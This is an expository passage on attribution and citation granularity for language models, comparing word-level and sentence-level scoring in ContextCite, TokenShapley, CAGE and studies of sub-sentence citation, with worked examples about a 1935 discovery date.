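Like the citation tests described earlier, ContextCite tries to identify the text that caused a statement, which may differ from the text that supports it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, the sentence can get a high score without supporting the statement. A sentence that states a fact may score near zero if the model already learned that fact in training.

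### Why words are harder to score than sentences

The same method can treat each word as a separate piece. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this with Llama-3-8B on DROP, a dataset of questions about short passages. ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, but its scores predicted the effects of randomly removing words less accurately than those of randomly removing sentences. They suggest this is because a statement may depend on many words, so fewer weights are zero, and because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

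The number of removals needed grows roughly with k log d, where d is the number of pieces and k is the number that matter. Suppose a text has 98 sentences of 20 words each, and ten words matter in each of two sentences. Removing words instead of sentences raises k from 2 to 20 and d from 98 to 1,960, so k log d becomes about 16 times as large. At that rate, 32 removals would become more than 500.

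A linear model can't represent dependence between words, so extra removals don't solve that problem. The sentence with two date phrases, "in 1935" and "before the Second World War", is an example. The table shows a linear model fitted by least squares, without LASSO's penalty, to the four probabilities given earlier.

| Text | Actual probability of REFUTES | Probability from the linear model |
|---|---|---|
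| Both date phrases | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Without "in 1935" | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Without "before the Second World War" | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Without either | 0.35 | 0.53 |

The two phrases have weights of 1.86 and 1.70, so the method detects both, unlike the leave-one-out test. But it overestimates the effect of removing one phrase and underestimates the effect of removing both. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to fail in this way when several parts of a context repeat the same information. They suggest checking its predictions on a few removals that were not used to fit it.

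Sentences seem to interact much less. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) found a correlation of 0.97 between the effect of removing a whole paragraph and the sum of the effects of removing its sentences one at a time. They can therefore save time by testing paragraphs first and then only the sentences in the most important ones. Extending this shortcut to words would be risky, since a date and its event may matter only together. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) gives an example of such pairs. For one prompt to the language model Gemma 3, a method that scored single tokens ranked "recipe", "vegan" and "butter" highest, while a method that scored pairs highlighted "honey" with "butter" and "is" with "vegan".

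Word scores can still show something that sentence scores don't. In one DROP example, Llama was asked how many points were scored in the third quarter of a football game, and it correctly answered that the quarter was scoreless. The highest-scoring word (14.1) was in the phrase "After a scoreless third quarter", and the next highest (7.09) was in a phrase about a scoreless first quarter. The first quarter was irrelevant to the question, but its description apparently made the model's wording more likely.

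### Giving credit to single tokens

TokenShapley is a cheaper way to score tokens. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, designed it for users who want to trace a particular number, year or name in an answer. Exact Shapley values are far too expensive to calculate for a language model with a long context, so TokenShapley calculates them for a much simpler predictor:

1. Store every token of the context together with a numerical representation of the text before it.
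2. Represent the question and the answer so far in the same way.
3. Find the stored tokens whose preceding text is most similar, and let them vote on the next token of the answer.
4. Calculate how much each stored token contributes, on average, to a correct vote.

If only the nearest token votes, as in the experiments, computation grows linearly with the number of tokens in the context. If several vote, it grows with the square of that number. Building the store is a separate step, done once for each context.

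On QuoteSum, a dataset in which annotators linked key words in answers to source passages, TokenShapley found the right passage for 92.5% of examples with Llama-3-8B. A method that compares the model's internal representations of tokens found it for 83.9%. On Verifiability-Granular, a smaller dataset of the same kind, the figures were 82.2% and 70.8%. These tests check whether the method found the right passage, so they provide little evidence of whether it found the right word within a sentence. They also compare its choices with human labels rather than with the information the model used.

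In the one test that involves the model, Xiao and colleagues removed the highest-scoring sentences from news articles and measured how far the log-probability of the model's summary fell. With Llama-3-8B, it fell by 1.01 for TokenShapley and 1.38 for ContextCite with 64 removals. They point out that ContextCite is designed to do well on this measure, but of their tests, this one comes closest to showing what information the model uses.

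TokenShapley has a more basic limitation as evidence of use, because a context token can receive positive credit only if it is identical to the answer token. If a model answers "1935" when asked when uranium-235 was discovered, the token "1935" in the evidence can receive positive credit, but "discovered" can't. The evidence would receive the same credit if the model had remembered the date and ignored the text. If the answer is REFUTES, a word that doesn't appear in the evidence, no token can receive positive credit. The Shapley values are computed exactly, but for the voting procedure rather than the language model.

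### What averaging hides

Some methods calculate scores for tokens and then combine them into one score per sentence. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace how the prompt influences a model's answer through the reasoning the model writes first. Their system, CAGE, can start from scores for the influence of each token on each later token. To score the influence of one sentence on another, it averages the scores for all pairs of tokens between them.

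Such an average can be the same for models that use a sentence in very different ways. In the table, three invented models each produce a one-token answer from the nine-word sentence "It was discovered in 1935 by Arthur Jeffrey Dempster". For simplicity, each word counts as one token.

| Words | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1935" | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| "Arthur", "Jeffrey" and "Dempster" | 0.02 each | 0.26 each | 0.10 each |
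| The other five words | 0.02 each | 0.02 each | 0.10 each |
| Total | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Model A depends mainly on the date, model B on the name, and model C on every word equally, but the sentence's average score is 0.10 in all three. The average also depends on sentence length. Adding nine words with scores of zero would halve it to 0.05, even though "1935" would still score 0.74 in model A. Reporting the highest token score alongside the average would distinguish the three models (0.74, 0.26 and 0.10), but the user would still need to see which token had that score.

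CAGE did better than the methods it extends in all the main faithfulness tests. But those tests remove whole sentences, so they couldn't detect the difference between models A and B.

Combining token scores makes sense because attention often spikes on punctuation and common words. For this reason, *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) scores whole sentences when tracing statements back through long conversations. Users learn very little from a high score on a full stop, though it may not be pure noise. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) cites evidence that a model's internal state at a full stop can summarise the sentence before it, and that models gather information about a name at its last token. If so, a high score on "Dempster" could reflect the whole name, and a high score on the full stop could reflect any fact in the sentence. Single-token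 scores would then be misleading about which words mattered, even before anyone averaged them.

### Citations that cut across sentences

Researchers who study citations choose smaller units for a different reason, to save readers time. Citations to such small units are still uncommon. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of evidence-based text generation, reports that 12% of studies link statements to single sentences and 2% to single tokens.

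Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, wrote rules for citing only the parts of a text that a reader needs. In their example, the question is when the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site. The sentence with the answer begins "Designated a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 1981" and then lists threats to "the reef", without naming it. The ideal citation leaves out the threats and, to identify the reef, adds a clause from an earlier sentence that names the Great Barrier Reef.

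Chen and colleagues annotated 800 examples and found that one complete sentence was the best citation in only 15% of them. In 35%, the sentence contained irrelevant material, and in 50%, the citation needed several separate segments. A sentence can therefore include irrelevant material and still omit material that the citation needs. Chen and colleagues also require fragments to be natural and readable, because the scattered words that attribution methods often highlight are hard to interpret.

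Models have trouble finding such fragments. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) found that language models were generally good at identifying relevant documents but struggled to find the exact supporting passage in them.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, measured how forcing models to cite small units affects citation quality. They divided documents into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and had four models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, cite chunks by number as they answered questions. The models always saw the complete document. A language model judged what share of the cited chunks was relevant and whether the chunks together supported the statement they were cited for, and the researchers combined the two judgments into one score. They compared only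 statements with similar amounts of cited text to keep the comparison fair.

The best chunk size scored between 2% and 97% higher than the smallest size available for comparison, with a median of 40%. Chunks of four or eight sentences usually did best. Answer correctness hardly changed, differing by between −2.3% and +4.4%. The results suggest that citing phrases would be harder still, but they don't prove it, because the study tested nothing smaller than a sentence.

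The scoring explains part of the gap. Suppose a model cites four consecutive sentences and only one is relevant. The citation scores 1 out of 4 for relevance if each sentence is a separate chunk, but 1 out of 1 if all four form a single chunk. Wang and colleagues reply that whether the cited text supports the statement doesn't depend on how the text is divided, and that the score for support usually fell with the largest chunks. This shows that bigger chunks aren't always better, but not how much of the improvement over single sentences was real. Either way, citing single sentences worked poorly for statements that needed a lot of evidence. Models cited about nine sentences at a time for these statements, and only 30% to 39% of the cited sentences were relevant.

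Neither study measures what information a model used. Chen and colleagues compare a model's citation with one that people wrote, and Wang and colleagues have a judge compare the cited text with the statement. Neither study removes the cited words and runs the model again. A model that answered from memory and found a suitable phrase afterwards could get a perfect score.

### The cost of a smaller unit

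A selected phrase can give a stronger guarantee than a sentence about which information the model uses, but a phrase such as "in 1935" may not contain enough to answer correctly. A model that must decide from such phrases alone either loses accuracy or learns to guess what is missing.

Short rationales can also mislead readers. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, built a system that selects a chosen percentage of the words in a film review. In one of their examples, a selector could pick "life-affirming" and leave out the "not" before it. They asked people to work out the model's label for 100 reviews from the selected words alone. When people saw 10% of the words, they were right 61% of the time with the system's selections and 63% of the time with words chosen at random. Longer selections helped more than random ones,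 and the benefit began to level off at around 40% of the text. These percentages may not apply to single sentences of evidence, which are much shorter than the reviews, but a phrase without its "not" would be just as misleading in fact-checking.

Even a one-word rationale doesn't show how the predictor uses that word. Given only "1935" and the claim that the discovery was in 2005, a predictor might compare the two years as dates, or it might answer REFUTES whenever the year in the evidence is missing from the claim. Both methods give the right answer here. If the claim were instead that the discovery happened before 2005, the first method would find that 1935 supports it, while the second would still answer REFUTES.
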